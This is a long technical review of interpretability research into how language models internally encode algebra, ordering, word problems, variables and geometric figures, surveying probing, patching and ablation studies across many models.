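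These subspaces are geometric encodings too, but they don't assign the symbols to points on a circle. Probes could detect from the first subspace whether each symbol was a candidate, and each symbol's probe direction partly matched the direction the model uses to score that symbol as an answer. The activations therefore encode which answers are still possible, and the model can pick t without representing it as a turn of 270 degrees.

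Todd and colleagues conclude that symbolic mechanisms replace Fourier features when symbols have no fixed meaning. Their patching experiments are good evidence for the mechanisms they found, but they have less direct evidence that the model has no hidden circle. Wurgaft and colleagues showed that Llama can arrange nouns into a grid from the prompt alone, so a model could in principle place symbols on a circle after reading enough facts.

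Among structures that obey fewer laws than groups, the model did worse on quasigroups, where cancellation always works, than on semigroups, where it can fail. This is puzzling, because we would expect the opposite if elimination is the main strategy for hard cases. The model failed almost completely on magmas, but magmas need not obey any law, so a missing fact can't be inferred anyway.

### What distance reveals

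*Geometric and algebraic inference in humans and neural networks* (Russin, Kim and colleagues, 2026) compares reasoning by position and by rule on transitive inference problems, such as concluding that A ranks above C because A ranks above B and B ranks above C. Someone who knows roughly how many people live in Brazil and Portugal can reason by position, comparing the two populations directly. But a reader working out from a list of statements whether Ana is taller than Dev may have to reason by rule, linking Ana to Ben, Ben to Cleo, and Cleo to Dev.

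The two methods should respond in opposite ways to distance, the number of places between the items in the ranking. Stored positions are easier to tell apart when they are further apart. If a learner reads each item's rank with independent, normally distributed errors of standard deviation σ, the chance of ordering two items correctly at distance d is

Φ(d / (σ√2))

where Φ is the cumulative normal probability. A longer chain, by contrast, has more links that can fail. If each link succeeds with probability p, and a broken chain leads to a guess between two answers, the chance of a correct answer is

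pᵈ + (1 − pᵈ)/2

With σ = 1 and p = 0.8, for illustration, the predictions cross almost at once.

| Distance | Stored positions | Chained relations |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 76% | 90% |
| 2 | 92% | 82% |
| 3 | 98% | 76% |
| 6 | over 99% | 63% |

Russin and colleagues first tested the idea on ten small transformers. They trained the networks to solve many different orderings by writing out steps, then trained them further on one fixed ordering of seven items, showing only neighbouring pairs. When the networks answered from memory about those seven items, they were more accurate on pairs that were further apart in the ordering. They were less accurate on more distant pairs, and needed more written steps, when they had to use relations given in the prompt about new items.

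Forty people showed the same pattern. Over 100 trials, each person learned one ordering of seven pictures by learning which of two pictures some imaginary aliens preferred. Later questions about those pictures were easier when the two pictures were farther apart in the ordering, though distance had no significant effect on response times. When the pictures were new and their relations were displayed on the screen, pairs that were farther apart were harder and took people longer.

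The language models were open and had 1 to 70 billion parameters. The familiar questions covered five rankings, including countries by population and animals by body mass. The new questions gave ten statements about the heights of eleven people. The models had to judge a comparison true or false without writing anything first. In 15 of 18 models, accuracy rose with the distance between the items on the familiar rankings and fell with distance on the new ones. However, Russin and colleagues note that earlier studies had found accuracy rising with distance even for relations given in the prompt. A model could produce that earlier result if it ranked the new items while reading and then compared their positions.

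When the statements in a prompt contradict what a model learned in training, reasoning by rule competes with reasoning by position. Russin and colleagues gave language models statements that put real rankings in true or reversed order, and instructed them to use only those statements. In 81 of 110 combinations of model and ranking, the models were more accurate when the statements were true. The results were similar in a second experiment, where 99 people judged animals' weights from eight statements. Distant pairs were easier when the statements matched reality and harder when they followed a shuffled order.

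### Separating the two mechanisms

Distance effects are indirect evidence, so the team also found the direction in the networks' activations that encodes a familiar item's rank and erased it at every layer. The small transformers became much less accurate on the familiar ordering and stopped favouring that ordering when the prompt reversed it. Their accuracy hardly changed when they wrote out their reasoning before answering.

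The researchers then ablated the attention heads that attended most to the relevant statements during reasoning, two in each small transformer. Unlike the first intervention, this left answers from memory as good as before but sharply reduced accuracy after reasoning on new items and reversed orderings. The same two interventions also separated the mechanisms in Qwen3-32B, where they ablated 32 of the model's 4,096 heads.

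This is strong evidence that one mechanism depends on stored rank and the other on reading the prompt. But the networks answered familiar questions directly and new ones after writing out steps, so the experiments don't show that the same heads cause accuracy to fall when a language model answers new questions without writing out steps. The researchers suggest that this drop might occur because a single forward pass has a limited number of layers in which to chain relations.

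What a network learns depends on how often items change places in its training data. Russin and colleagues trained networks on 100 orderings of the same items, varying how unevenly the orderings occurred. Networks trained mostly on a few orderings learned those well but did poorly on new ones. When all the orderings were about equally common, the networks relied on the prompt. Networks trained on data between these extremes could do both. Conflict between the orderings mattered more than their number. Networks coped better with ten orderings of different items than with ten orderings of the same items. Algebra is an extreme case of such conflict, and so was the training data for *In-Context Algebra*, which may be why that model learned to use relations instead of memorising positions.

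The distance test requires only answers, so researchers can use it on people and on models whose activations they can't inspect. To apply it to algebra, they could give a model a list of inequalities between letters and ask about pairs at different distances. Accuracy that rose with distance would suggest the model had placed the letters along a scale, while accuracy that fell would suggest it was chaining the inequalities.

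But the test can't identify the shape of an encoding, and some results fit neither pattern. For example, Levy and Geva found that Llama 3 8B was no worse at comparing close numbers than distant ones.

### Planning a word problem before calculating

To solve a word problem, a model has to find the right rule, in the form of an expression, and then compute its value. In *Can LLMs Reason Abstractly Over Math Word Problems Without CoT?*, Cheng, Cao and colleagues (2025) tested the two skills separately by asking models for the expression alone, with either numbers or letters in the problem. When they answered without writing out steps, models from the Llama 3 and Qwen2.5 families made fewer errors in forming the expression than in computing its value.

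They also found the two steps inside Llama-3 8B on simple problems. Around layers 13 and 14, attention heads bring information about the operation to the last token. The numbers arrive at layers 15 and 16, and the MLPs begin to compute at layer 18. When the researchers patched an activation from a problem whose answer was "x − y" into one that called for 5 + 3, the model computed 5 − 3 instead. The source problem contained no numbers, so the patch must have transferred the operation without the values. This is good evidence that the model represents the rule separately from what it applies to.

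Qu and Gomes (2026) divide the process further in *A Four-Stage Decomposition of Word-Problem Solving and Mechanistic Fragility*. Their main model was Llama-3.3-70B, which has 80 layers. In one example, ducks lay 16 eggs a day, and their owner eats 3, bakes with 4 and sells the rest for $2 each. The probes in the table read the activation just before the model gives its answer.

| Stage | Form of the egg problem | Boundary | Evidence from probes |
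|---|---|---|---|
| Remove the story | some eggs are laid, some used, the rest sold | layer 22 | accuracy for names and objects falls from 78% to 53%, about chance |
| Plan the operations | (x − y − z) × u | layer 36 | none |
| Insert the numbers | (16 − 3 − 4) × 2 | layer 40 | accuracy for the numbers jumps from chance to 77% |
| Compute | 18 | layer 80 | accuracy for the answer rises from chance to 93% |

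The researchers placed the boundaries by measuring how similar the activations for different problems were at each layer. At layers 22 and 36, activations became less similar for problems with different outlines but stayed as similar as before for problems that differed only in names and numbers. At layer 40, activations for the latter problems also began to diverge, as they should when the numbers enter the computation.

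Probes couldn't test the planning stage because the same plan can be written as many equivalent formulas. Qu and Gomes used patching instead. They paired problems that needed one extra operation with problems that instead had a clause of the same length requiring no operation. Then they replaced the activations across the text of the problem with the extra operation with those from the simpler problem, and let the model write out its solution. Before layer 22, the replacement had its full effect on the answer. By layer 36, the effect had fallen to 21%.

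In a second experiment, the researchers gave the model a written solution that left out the extra operation. Replacing a single activation at the end of that solution could make the model accept it as complete. The effect was 8% at layer 30 and 88% at layer 36. By contrast, the effect of replacing the activations for the numbers in the question changed most sharply at layer 40, where it fell from 62% to 26% within a single layer, just as information about the numbers reached the answer position.

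These patches show that information about the operations and information about the numbers move at different depths. They are weaker evidence that the model has a plan in the form of an expression, because a patch to the question stops working once the relevant information has moved to later tokens, whatever its form.

The staged account also helps explain why irrelevant sentences lower models' accuracy, a known weakness. When the model wrote out its reasoning, an irrelevant sentence containing a number lowered its accuracy from 95.0% to 78.0%, while a neutral sentence with the same number lowered it only to 89.8%. Qu and Gomes replaced the activations from the distracting problem with those from the neutral one. This corrected the answer completely when done at layers up to 22, but had little effect by layer 36. The error therefore arises while the model works out which operations to use,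 before the numbers reach the answer position.

The team traced the error to 297 attention heads between layers 23 and 36. Of these, 163 pushed the model towards a sentence that used the irrelevant number, and 134 pushed against it. Ablating all 297 reduced accuracy on problems the model normally solves from 100% to 2%, while ablating the same number of heads elsewhere left it at 98%. To check whether general damage caused the drop, two people classified a sample of the failures without knowing which heads had been ablated. They agreed that the model had chosen the wrong operations in 91% of the cases, compared with 10% after the control ablation.

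Doubling the output of the 134 opposing heads corrected 51% of the distracted answers, compared with 19% for random heads. But doubling the other 163 heads also corrected 33%, which is hard to explain if their main role is to make the model use the distractor. Most of these heads probably have several functions.

The same order of stages appeared in Gemma-2-9B and Qwen-2.5-14B, but at different relative depths. If these models calculate with circles, they can do so at the answer position only after the numbers reach it, when the rule is already largely in place. Qu and Gomes didn't test whether the final stage uses circles.

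### How does a model hold an unknown?

There seems to be no direct study of how a language model represents the unknown while it solves a linear equation such as 3x + 5 = 20, or a quadratic equation. Kantamneni and Tegmark tested the equation x − a = 0, which required the model only to copy a number. There is equally little work on polynomials. *Discovering Hidden Algebraic Structures via Transformers with Rank-Aware Beam GRPO* (2025) reports attention heads that focus on particular tokens within each term of a polynomial, but attention patterns alone can't show what the model represents about x.

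Researchers know more about how models handle letters whose values the text provides. In *How Do Transformers Learn Variable Binding in Symbolic Programs?*, Wu, Geiger and Millière (2025) trained a transformer to follow up to four assignments in a row, as in a = b, b = c, c = 7. The model first guessed among the numbers, then favoured assignments near the start of the program, and finally learned to follow the chain reliably.

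The model in *Unlocking Out-of-Distribution Generalization in Transformers via Recursive Latent Space Reasoning* (2025) had to add several named variables modulo 23. Attention in its first layer identifies the names, attention in the second retrieves their values from earlier equations, and the last MLP adds them. A model that looks up each letter's value by rule and then adds the values can use the same representation of 7 whichever letter stands for it.

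Equations with an unwritten intermediate value are closer to school algebra. Merin (2026), in *Copied, Mixed or Computed?*, gave Qwen2.5-7B problems such as a = 1 + b, b = 3 + 2, and asked for a. The model had to answer 6 immediately, without first writing that b is 5. A probe at the last token of the prompt identified b correctly up to 58% of the time, compared with 20% for always choosing the most common value.

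That result may not mean that the model has worked out b. In other experiments, Merin changed a single word or digit in a prompt and found that every change left a trace in the activation at the last token, even when it was to a colour word in an irrelevant sentence. The probe for b may therefore be picking up traces of the 3 and the 2. Ordinary probes can also miss information that is present. In most cases, they read a digit copied from a word problem only 12% to 27% of the time, although comparing prompts that differed only in that digit showed that it was there.

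Merin therefore used patching, with pairs of problems that have the same answer:

| | First equation | Second equation | Value of b | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Target | a = 1 + b | b = 3 + 2 | 5 | 6 |
| Source | a = 2 + b | b = 3 + 1 | 4 | 6 |
| Prediction if the patch transfers b | a = 1 + b | (patched) | 4 | 5 |

At every layer, the patch replaced the activations at all five tokens between the second equation and the position where the model produces its answer. If those tokens carried the value of b, Qwen should add the target's 1 to the source's 4 and answer 5, which is wrong for both problems. It did so in only 0.2% to 0.3% of pairs. Replacing the activations at the digit that differed between the second equations produced the predicted answer in 88% to 90% of pairs.

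Qwen seems to return to the digits late in the network instead of storing b as a separate value and carrying it forward. Patches at the digits' tokens still worked after layer 22 of 28 but had almost no effect after layer 23. However, when the pairs had different answers and the same number in the first equation, patching the five tokens transferred the source's answer in about 8% of cases, so these tokens may weakly carry the final answer or some combination of the inputs.

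The same model can hold an unwritten value in another task. It is given a city and asked for the capital of that city's country, so it must identify the country without naming it. Replacing the activation at the city's name with one for a city in another country changed the answer to that country's capital in 82% to 84% of prompts. The country could also be read from the activation at the last token with 92% to 100% accuracy from layer 12 onwards, but replacing that activation had no effect through layer 20.

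*LLMs Faithfully and Iteratively Compute Answers During CoT (2024)* used probes and patching to argue that models work out such intermediate values only while writing their reasoning. Merin's result for direct answers fits that conclusion, but it comes from one model, Qwen, which might have partly memorised the single-digit sums used. The problems also give b directly, so the model can substitute and add. To solve 3x + 5 = 20, it would have to subtract 5 and then divide by 3, and none of these experiments tests whether a model represents x while doing so.

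## Do models form a figure when they solve geometry problems?

Small networks trained to place points on a grid build something like a figure, but nobody has shown that an ordinary language model builds one when it solves a geometry problem. Probes can recover some spatial relations from the activations of pretrained models, but the models often answer questions about those relations badly. Many also solve fewer problems when the text gives vectors instead of lengths and angles.

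An inner figure would be an encoding, not necessarily a picture-like one, that gives the points of a problem positions relative to one another. A later layer could then extract a distance or a relation that the text never states.

AlphaGeometry (Trinh and colleagues, 2024) solved geometry problems from the International Mathematical Olympiad by combining a program that deduces facts by fixed rules with a transformer that suggested auxiliary points, the extra points that often make a proof possible. The transformer received each problem as a list of relations. *Geometric Reasoning in the Embedding Space* (Mojžíšek, Hůla and colleagues, 2025) points out that it is unclear whether the transformer represented those relations in terms of positions and distances or as abstract symbols.

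### Placing hidden points on a grid

Mojžíšek and colleagues studied an easier task that they could analyse in detail. A network receives the positions of a few points on a 20-by-20 grid and a list of constraints, and has to work out where the hidden points are. There are four kinds of constraint:

- midpoint: one point is halfway between two others
- reflection: two points mirror each other across the line through two others
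- square: four points, in a fixed order, are the corners of a square
- translation: the step from C to D is the same as the step from A to B

In one example, A is at (5, 2), B at (2, 2) and C at (4, 3). The constraints are a translation of A, B, C and D, a square BDEF and a square BFGH.

| Constraint | Calculation | Hidden points |
|---|---|---|
| Translation | A to B is (−3, 0), so D is C + (−3, 0) | D = (1, 3) |
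| Square BDEF | B to D is (−1, 1), and a quarter turn makes it (−1, −1) | E = (0, 2), F = (1, 1) |
| Square BFGH | B to F is (−1, −1), and a quarter turn makes it (1, −1) | G = (2, 0), H = (3, 1) |

The order matters. A network that drew BFGH before it had found F could produce a perfect square in the wrong place.

Most of the analysis concerns a graph neural network, in which information passes only between linked items. Here every point and every constraint has its own vector, and each constraint is linked to the points it mentions. A known point has the vector for its grid position, while a hidden point starts with a random one. The network then repeats two updates, normally for 15 rounds:

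constraint vector ← U(vectors of its points, old constraint vector)

point vector ← V(sum of the vectors of its constraints, old point vector)

U and V are small trained networks, with a separate U for each kind of constraint. In the example, F receives information from both squares, and G only from the second. Each hidden point has a vector x, and each of the 400 grid positions has a vector w. After the last round, the network places each hidden point at the position with the largest w · x.

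The network receives only an index number for each position, with no information that position 42, which is (2, 2), is next to position 43, which is (3, 2). During training, however, the 400 position vectors formed a grid, with neighbouring positions next to each other. Principal component analysis shows that the grid is curved like a cup, with most of the variance spread over about five directions, but small patches are nearly flat.

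The team also tracked the hidden points from round to round by plotting each one at the grid position closest to its vector. In a problem with two translations and two squares, the network placed the points determined by the translations first. The squares began as irregular quadrilaterals and gradually became exact. Mojžíšek and colleagues compare this to continuous optimisation, in which a program keeps adjusting a rough solution.

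The network's errors fit this description. On problems harder than those in its training data, the network completely solved 76.7% after 15 rounds and 93.6% after 23. Points that depended on two or three constraints in a row were correct over 90% of the time, but points that depended on ten or more were correct less than 20% of the time. Most wrong answers were close to the right position.

### Does the network use the grid?

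The constraints receive a known point's position only through its vector, so the network must use those vectors. But it may not use their arrangement, since it could treat the 400 vectors as separate labels.

The evidence against this is indirect. Errors that land near the target suggest that distance in the sheet matters to the output. The network also learned faster when the researchers arranged the position vectors as a grid before training. It reached 90% accuracy within 10 passes through the data, compared with almost 50 passes from a random start, though both versions were equally accurate after 100. But the researchers only observed the vectors while the network worked. A direct test would change a hidden point's vector partway through the calculation and check whether the points that depend on it move too.

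The final positions are also weaker evidence than they seem, because the network's answer is the position whose vector best matches x, so a hidden point must end up in the right place whenever the answer is correct. The point's path is more informative, because nothing in the training required intermediate rounds to resemble a distorted version of the figure.

There is less evidence of an inner figure in the transformer, whose design is closer to that of a language model. The transformer had six layers and predicted one hidden point at a time.

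| | Graph network | Transformer |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | 1.5 million | 5.1 million |
| Hidden points correct, 20-by-20 grid | 99.5% | about 30%, with up to six constraints |
| Largest grid with about 90% or more correct | 80 by 80 | 10 by 10, with up to two constraints |
| Position vectors form a grid | yes | yes, on the 10-by-10 grid |
| Hidden points seen moving into place | yes | not shown |

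The transformer therefore learned which positions are neighbours, but the study doesn't show that it assembles them into a figure. Its accuracy was probably poor partly because it has to resolve the whole chain of constraints in a single forward pass, while the graph network can keep updating all the hidden points together. When the team trained the transformer to write out a solver's steps, its accuracy on the larger grid rose to about 50%.

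### Spatial words in pretrained models

A pretrained language model has to build any figure it forms from sentences, because it doesn't get a separate vector for each point in a problem. In *Linear Spatial World Models Emerge in Large Language Models*, Tehenan, Moya and colleagues (2025) looked for the simplest parts of such a figure in Llama-3.2-3B. They gave the model sentences such as "The cup is above the table" and examined the activation just before the full stop.

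In ordinary space, "below" is the opposite of "above", and "above and to the right" is the sum of "above" and "right". The corresponding directions in Llama matched this pattern only loosely. At layer 24, the directions for left and right were within 15 degrees of being exact opposites, but those for above and below were off by 63 degrees, and those for in front and behind by 84. The direction for a diagonal relation was on average 67 degrees from the sum of its two parts. After the researchers projected the activations onto a few principal components, opposites were off by 5 to 12 degrees and diagonals by 6.

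The projection shows that part of the activation is arranged like the axes of space. But each sentence contained the spatial word, so these directions may encode the meanings of words rather than the positions of objects. Tehenan and colleagues also steered the model along these directions and report that the model uses them. They counted an attempt as successful if the output named the intended relation, which a model could do without combining several relations into a layout.

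An, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *From Human Cognition to Neural Activations*, used three tasks that do require such combinations. In the first, models had to work out how the first object in a series relates to the last from the relations between neighbouring objects, such as A is left of B and B is above C. In the second, they had to work out which way someone faces after a series of turns from a given starting direction. In the third, they had to find the final position after moves, reflections, rotations and changes of scale, starting from the origin. The models had to choose an answer without writing out any steps.

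For each task, the team trained linear probes to predict the underlying spatial quantity from the activations. The table shows the results for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct in English.

| Task | Correct answers | Best probe (R²) |
|---|---|---|
| Relation between two objects | 49% | 0.37 |
| Direction after several turns | 28% | about 0 |
| Position after several operations | 62% | 0.40 |

These values are far below the R² of 0.985 that a probe reached for the character count in Claude 3.5 Haiku. The probes worked best in the middle layers and much worse near the final layer.

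The result for directions is the most relevant to circular encodings. If θ is the direction the person faces, the probe couldn't predict cos θ or sin θ from any layer. The model also answered these questions at about chance level, so it hadn't learned to keep track of the direction, at least without writing anything out. The result therefore doesn't show that a model can solve the task without a circle.

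For the position task, the researchers replaced middle-layer activations with those for a different position. The model's answers shifted towards that position, most strongly when the replaced activations were in layers 14 to 18. These layers therefore carry information that the answer depends on, but the same shift could occur whether the model stores a point in space or three separate numbers. An and colleagues found that many errors on this task were purely arithmetic, and they think success partly reflects skill with numbers. Errors on the relation task often got one axis right and another wrong, as we might expect if the model handles left–right and up–down separately.

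They also used a sparse autoencoder, which extracts a dictionary of features like the one in the character-counting study, to look for features that respond to spatial quantities. Only 12% to 18% of these were shared between tasks. When the team compared English, Chinese and Arabic versions, spatial information appeared at similar layers, but the features that mattered most to the answers overlapped little between languages. If a model used a single inner figure for every task and language, its features should overlap more.

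Ablating the most important spatial features reduced accuracy by 14.5% on positions and 29% on directions, while ablating other features had almost no effect. The 29% can't be percentage points, because accuracy on directions was only 28% before ablation. If it is a relative drop, accuracy fell to about 20%, a difference of 16 questions out of 200 on a task where the model was already guessing. This drop isn't good evidence that the model uses an encoding of direction, especially as the probe didn't detect one.

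### Relations that the model fails to report

A model can also contain geometric information that its answers don't reflect. In *Decodable but Not Actionable*, Liang, Cheng and Wajid (2026) gave eight pretrained models engineering sketches as text, listing the type and coordinates of each element, such as a line or circle, but omitting the labels for how the elements relate. They then used a probe to classify the relation between two elements from the models' activations, with eight categories including parallel, tangent and concentric.

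The researchers scored the probes with macro-F1, which balances missed cases against false alarms and gives every option equal weight. A perfect score is 1, and guessing scores 0.125. The probes scored 0.68 to 0.72. When asked to complete the relation for the same kind of pair, the models scored 0.03 to 0.34. Mistral-7B answered "coincident" almost every time.

The controls weaken the evidence from the probes. Probes on models with random weights scored 0.48 to 0.55, and a standard classifier given the raw coordinates reached about 0.70. The relation follows from the numbers in the text, so a probe may compute part of it. Pretraining did make the relation easier to recover, raising probe scores by about 0.2.

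The researchers also probed for whether a sketch's constraints leave some element free to move, fix everything exactly, or include more than necessary. An inner figure should be particularly useful here because the answer depends on all the elements together. Yet pretraining raised the probe's score by only 0.04 to 0.05 above the score for random weights. This result is only a rough guide because the labels came from a simple count of constraints, which can misclassify sketches with redundant ones.

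To test whether the information could control the answer, Liang and colleagues steered three models from "no constraint" towards "parallel". This changed the answer to "parallel" in at most 7% of cases, no more reliably than steering in random directions did. In another experiment, they added noise to one element's input and then restored its original activation at layer 4. Restoring it recovered the probe's original reading in 75% to 84% of the cases where the noise had changed it. Because this result is about the probe's reading, it doesn't show that the model uses the relation when it answers.

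Some of the gap may come from the unusual answer format. After light fine-tuning on 400 labelled pairs, the three models scored 0.64 to 0.70, close to the original probes. A classifier trained on only the coordinates of the same pairs scored less than 0.5, so the pretrained activations seem to be a useful starting point. But fine-tuning can also create new features, so the improvement doesn't prove that the models already represented the relations and only failed to express them.

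### One problem in three forms

If a model formed the same internal figure however a geometry problem was described, the wording should matter little. Jawandhia, Sinha and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Measuring Representation Robustness in Large Language Models for Geometry* with 158 problems from Indian school textbooks. They wrote each problem in three forms: Euclidean (with lengths, angles and named shapes), coordinate and vector.

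For instance, the problem might be to find the area of a right triangle. The Euclidean version could give the shorter sides as 5 and 12, the coordinate version could put the corners at (0, 0), (5, 0) and (0, 12), and the vector version could give the two sides as 5i and 12j. The area is 30 in every case.

The table shows six of the eleven models. The last column shows the share of problems solved in vector form that the model also solved in both other forms, calculated from the study's counts.

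| Model | Euclidean | Coordinate | Vector | All three | Vector successes also solved in both other forms |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 60% | 53% | 46% | 40% | 86% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 58% | 56% | 45% | 39% | 87% |
| GPT-5.1 | 54% | 56% | 50% | 47% | 94% |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 77% | 78% | 72% | 67% | 92% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 32% | 21% | 23% | 12% | 53% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 21% | 14% | 13% | 4% | 33% |

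The largest gap was 14 percentage points, for Claude Haiku 4.5. For eight of the eleven models, the form still made a significant difference after the researchers accounted for text length and symbol density.

These gaps are evidence against the idea that models reliably translate all three forms into the same figure and then solve the problem from that figure alone. They don't rule out an inner figure, because a model could form one correctly and still follow the method the wording suggests. For the triangle, the Euclidean method is to halve 5 × 12. The general vector method is to subtract coordinates to get two sides, take their cross product and halve its length, which gives many more chances for a mistake. Jawandhia and colleagues found that models often state the right vector formula and then make a sign error.

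Equal accuracy wouldn't have proved that models form a figure either, because a model that was good at algebra could solve all three versions without one. The high overlap for the stronger models can also be explained without a figure, since some problems are easy in any version. To look for a shared figure, researchers would have to compare the activations for the three versions and test whether patching activations from one version into another carries over the positions of the points.

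In a follow-up, the team asked six models to rewrite coordinate and vector problems in Euclidean form before solving them. Gemini 2.5 Flash's accuracy on vector problems rose from 45% to 97%, and the gap for Claude Haiku shrank from 14 points to 2. Llama 3.1 8B hardly improved, from 13% to 16%. The researchers conclude that the stronger models could solve the problems all along but were held back by the form.

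But the conversion can't explain the whole improvement, because Claude Haiku's accuracy also rose from 60% to about 95% on the Euclidean problems, which were already in the target form. Something else in the two-stage procedure must have helped, perhaps the second pass or the different instructions. The narrower gap is also partly a ceiling effect, because when a model gets nearly everything right, its accuracy can't differ much between forms.

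### Drawing and imagining a figure

Another approach is to ask a model to draw the figure. In *Solving Is Not Drawing*, Peng, Kim and colleagues (2026) collected 954 geometry problems from mathematics competitions and had five models write code in Asymptote, a language for technical drawings. 36% of the programs ran. Another model rated the drawings at about 47 out of 100 for geometric similarity to human drawings. When given a full written solution, the models wrote code closer to the human version, but the drawings from all five were rated lower.

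Peng and colleagues contrast these low ratings with published scores of roughly 87% to 100% on AIME 2025, a similar competition. They didn't have the models solve the 954 problems, and some of the published scores are for related models. A program can also fail because of a syntax error unrelated to geometry. The low ratings suggest that a model can solve a problem without forming an accurate figure that it can put into code, but they provide little evidence about its activations.

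Success at imagining shapes also does not require an inner picture. In *Artificial Phantasia*, McCarty and Morales (2025) asked language models and 100 people to follow instructions such as to imagine a capital D, turn it 90 degrees to the left, and attach a J to the bottom. The result looks like an umbrella. People scored an average of 2.85 out of 5 on 60 such items, while OpenAI's o3 scored 3.13, GPT-5 3.35 and Gemini 3 Pro 3.65.

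Psychologists have often thought that this task requires a mental picture. Two results suggest that the models relied on something closer to verbal reasoning. GPT-5's score fell to 2.04 when it could do only minimal reasoning before answering, and o3 did worse, at 2.77, when it generated an image at each step. Neither result shows which encoding the models used, because McCarty and Morales tested only the models' answers.

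### A workspace built into the model

For comparison, Magnan and Kozlowski (2026), in *The Missing Root*, built a model that has an inner figure by design. They added a geometric workspace to Qwen3-1.7B, a small open language model, along with extra layers that increased its weights by 4.4%. The workspace stores 37 numbers for each object. Five give its position, angle and size:

(x, y, cos θ, sin θ, s)

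The other 32 describe its outline. The angle is therefore encoded as a point on a circle, like the Fourier features in earlier sections, but here the researchers chose the encoding.

The model reads a description, creates the objects and updates their numbers as the text moves or turns them. Suppose a triangle starts at (−0.6, 0), a cup is at (0.2, 0), and the text moves the triangle 0.8 units to the right. An ordinary language model could add −0.6 and 0.8 to get 0.2 and conclude that the triangle is in the cup without forming a figure. To prevent this, the researchers hide all the earlier text when the model answers, so that it sees only the question and the current workspace.

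The researchers then erased the workspace by setting its numbers to zero, or scrambled it with random ones. On 200 problems that described a layout only in words, such as one object being to the left of another, accuracy on yes-or-no questions fell from 100% to about 50%, which is chance. They used a separate set of 300 problems to identify which abilities depended on the workspace.

| Question | Normal workspace | Erased or scrambled |
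|---|---|---|
| All questions | 71% | 36–38% |
| Name an object from its shape | 100% | 0% |
| Relative position or nearest object | 98% | 54–57% |
| Contact and gaps between outlines | 55% | 26–30% |
| Puzzles with several conditions | 64% | 39–41% |

The model answers well with its inner figure, but its accuracy falls to or near chance when the figure is removed, so its answers causally depend on the figure. Replacing the model's own final workspace with the exact correct one left overall accuracy almost unchanged, at 70%, so the model had also built the figure accurately.

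The model depends on the workspace because the design hides the text, leaving it nothing else to read. This dependence is not evidence that unmodified Qwen3-1.7B, or any other ordinary model, has such a workspace. A more specific test would insert a different but coherent scene and check whether the model gives the answer for that scene.

Even with an exact figure in its workspace, the model answered only 58% of the questions about contact and gaps correctly. A model can store the positions and shapes of objects without being able to calculate with them, so poor answers from an ordinary model don't by themselves show that it lacks a figure.

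In *From Symbolic to Geometric*, Chu, Azarijoo and colleagues (2026) also add geometry from outside, by feeding a language model vectors that encode the shapes and locations of places on a map. They call the spatial ability of ordinary models "largely symbolic", meaning that it comes from patterns in language about space. That view motivates their design, but better performance with the added vectors can't establish what a model does internally without them.

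*LatentGeo* (2026) is closer to AlphaGeometry's use of auxiliary points. It trains a vision-language model to use extra internal tokens in place of auxiliary constructions, such as an added line. In four example problems, the parts of the image that most affected this model's output were near where those constructions belong, while an ordinary model's output also depended on the background. These results show which parts of the image matter, but the extra tokens could direct the model to the right region without encoding the line.

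## What changes when a model writes out its steps?

When a language model writes out its steps, it can put an intermediate result into the text and read it back later, so no single forward pass has to do the whole calculation. An encoding found in one forward pass may therefore explain only a small part of how the model solves a long problem.

By late 2026, language models had proved conjectures that had been open for decades, and they do most hard mathematics through long written reasoning. Researchers can trace only far smaller calculations, such as addition modulo 113 in a one-layer transformer, sums of two numbers below 100 in the 6-billion-parameter GPT-J, and questions about months in Llama-3.1-8B. Each of these takes only a forward pass or so. Even studies that follow reasoning over several steps mostly use school word problems and models with fewer than 5 billion parameters. No study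 seems to have traced a geometric encoding through a long written proof.

Writing helps because a model has a fixed number of layers, which limits how many steps it can take without writing. *Opening the Black Box* (Pan, Liang and colleagues, 2026) surveys research on this limit. Theorists have shown that a transformer of fixed depth can't solve some problems that need more successive steps as the input grows, such as deciding whether two points in a large network are connected. Models also take shortcuts when they calculate without writing. In one set of arithmetic problems, they treated every operation as if order didn't matter, which worked until the researchers shuffled the premises. Each written token starts another forward pass, so a model that writes can take more steps than it has layers. This may be why Russin and colleagues' small transformers needed more written steps to link items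 further apart in an ordering.

### Three places for an intermediate result

A model can work out (4 + 17) × 2 + 7 = 49 by first finding 21 and then 42. The table shows three ways 21 could reach the next step.

| Where 21 is | How the next step gets it | What limits the method |
|---|---|---|
| In the text | The model writes "21", and attention heads read it in later passes | Everything passed on has to fit into tokens |
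| In the activations of one pass | Earlier layers compute 21, and later layers double it | The number of layers |
| In a continuous vector | The model feeds an activation that encodes 21 back in as its next input | The number of vectors, which the designers usually fix |

A model can combine written steps with internal computation. To write "4 + 17 = 21", it still has to add 4 and 17 internally in the pass that produces "21". It could use circles like those in GPT-J to do this addition, while the text records which numbers to combine next. Pan and colleagues describe "iteration heads", attention heads that read a written "Step 4" to produce "Step 5". Training can also move steps out of the text, as when Bai and colleagues gradually removed the written steps from multiplication problems.

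Models that feed vectors back in are called latent-reasoning models. For a set number of steps, they make the next input from the last activation instead of picking a token:

h(t) = F(prompt, e(1), ..., e(t))

e(t+1) = g(h(t))

Here F is the transformer, h(t) is its last-layer activation at the newest position, and e(t+1) is the next input. The function g either leaves the activation unchanged or applies a small learned change. Picking the token "21" discards all other information in the activation, such as the probability of 22, but a vector can keep it.

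### Silent steps in a calculation

Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, looked for silent results in Claude models with a method they call the Jacobian lens. For every token in the vocabulary, the lens estimates how strongly an activation tends to make the model produce that token, either immediately or later in the text. For layer l, they calculate

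J(l) = average of ∂h(final, t′) / ∂h(l, t)

over 1,000 prompts and all positions t′ from t onwards. The derivative measures how much a small change to the activation at layer l changes the activation at the end of the model. Multiplying an activation by J(l) and then applying the model's usual final step gives a ranked list of tokens.

The team asked Claude Opus 4.5 to complete "calc: ( 4 + 17 ) * 2 + 7 =" with only the answer. The intermediate results, 21 and 42, and the answer, 49, rose in the rankings together until about 71% of the way through the model, where 21 reached the top. The number 42 reached the top about 8% of the model's depth later, and 49 did so only in the last layers. The researchers also report that activation patching showed that the same depths mattered for the answer.

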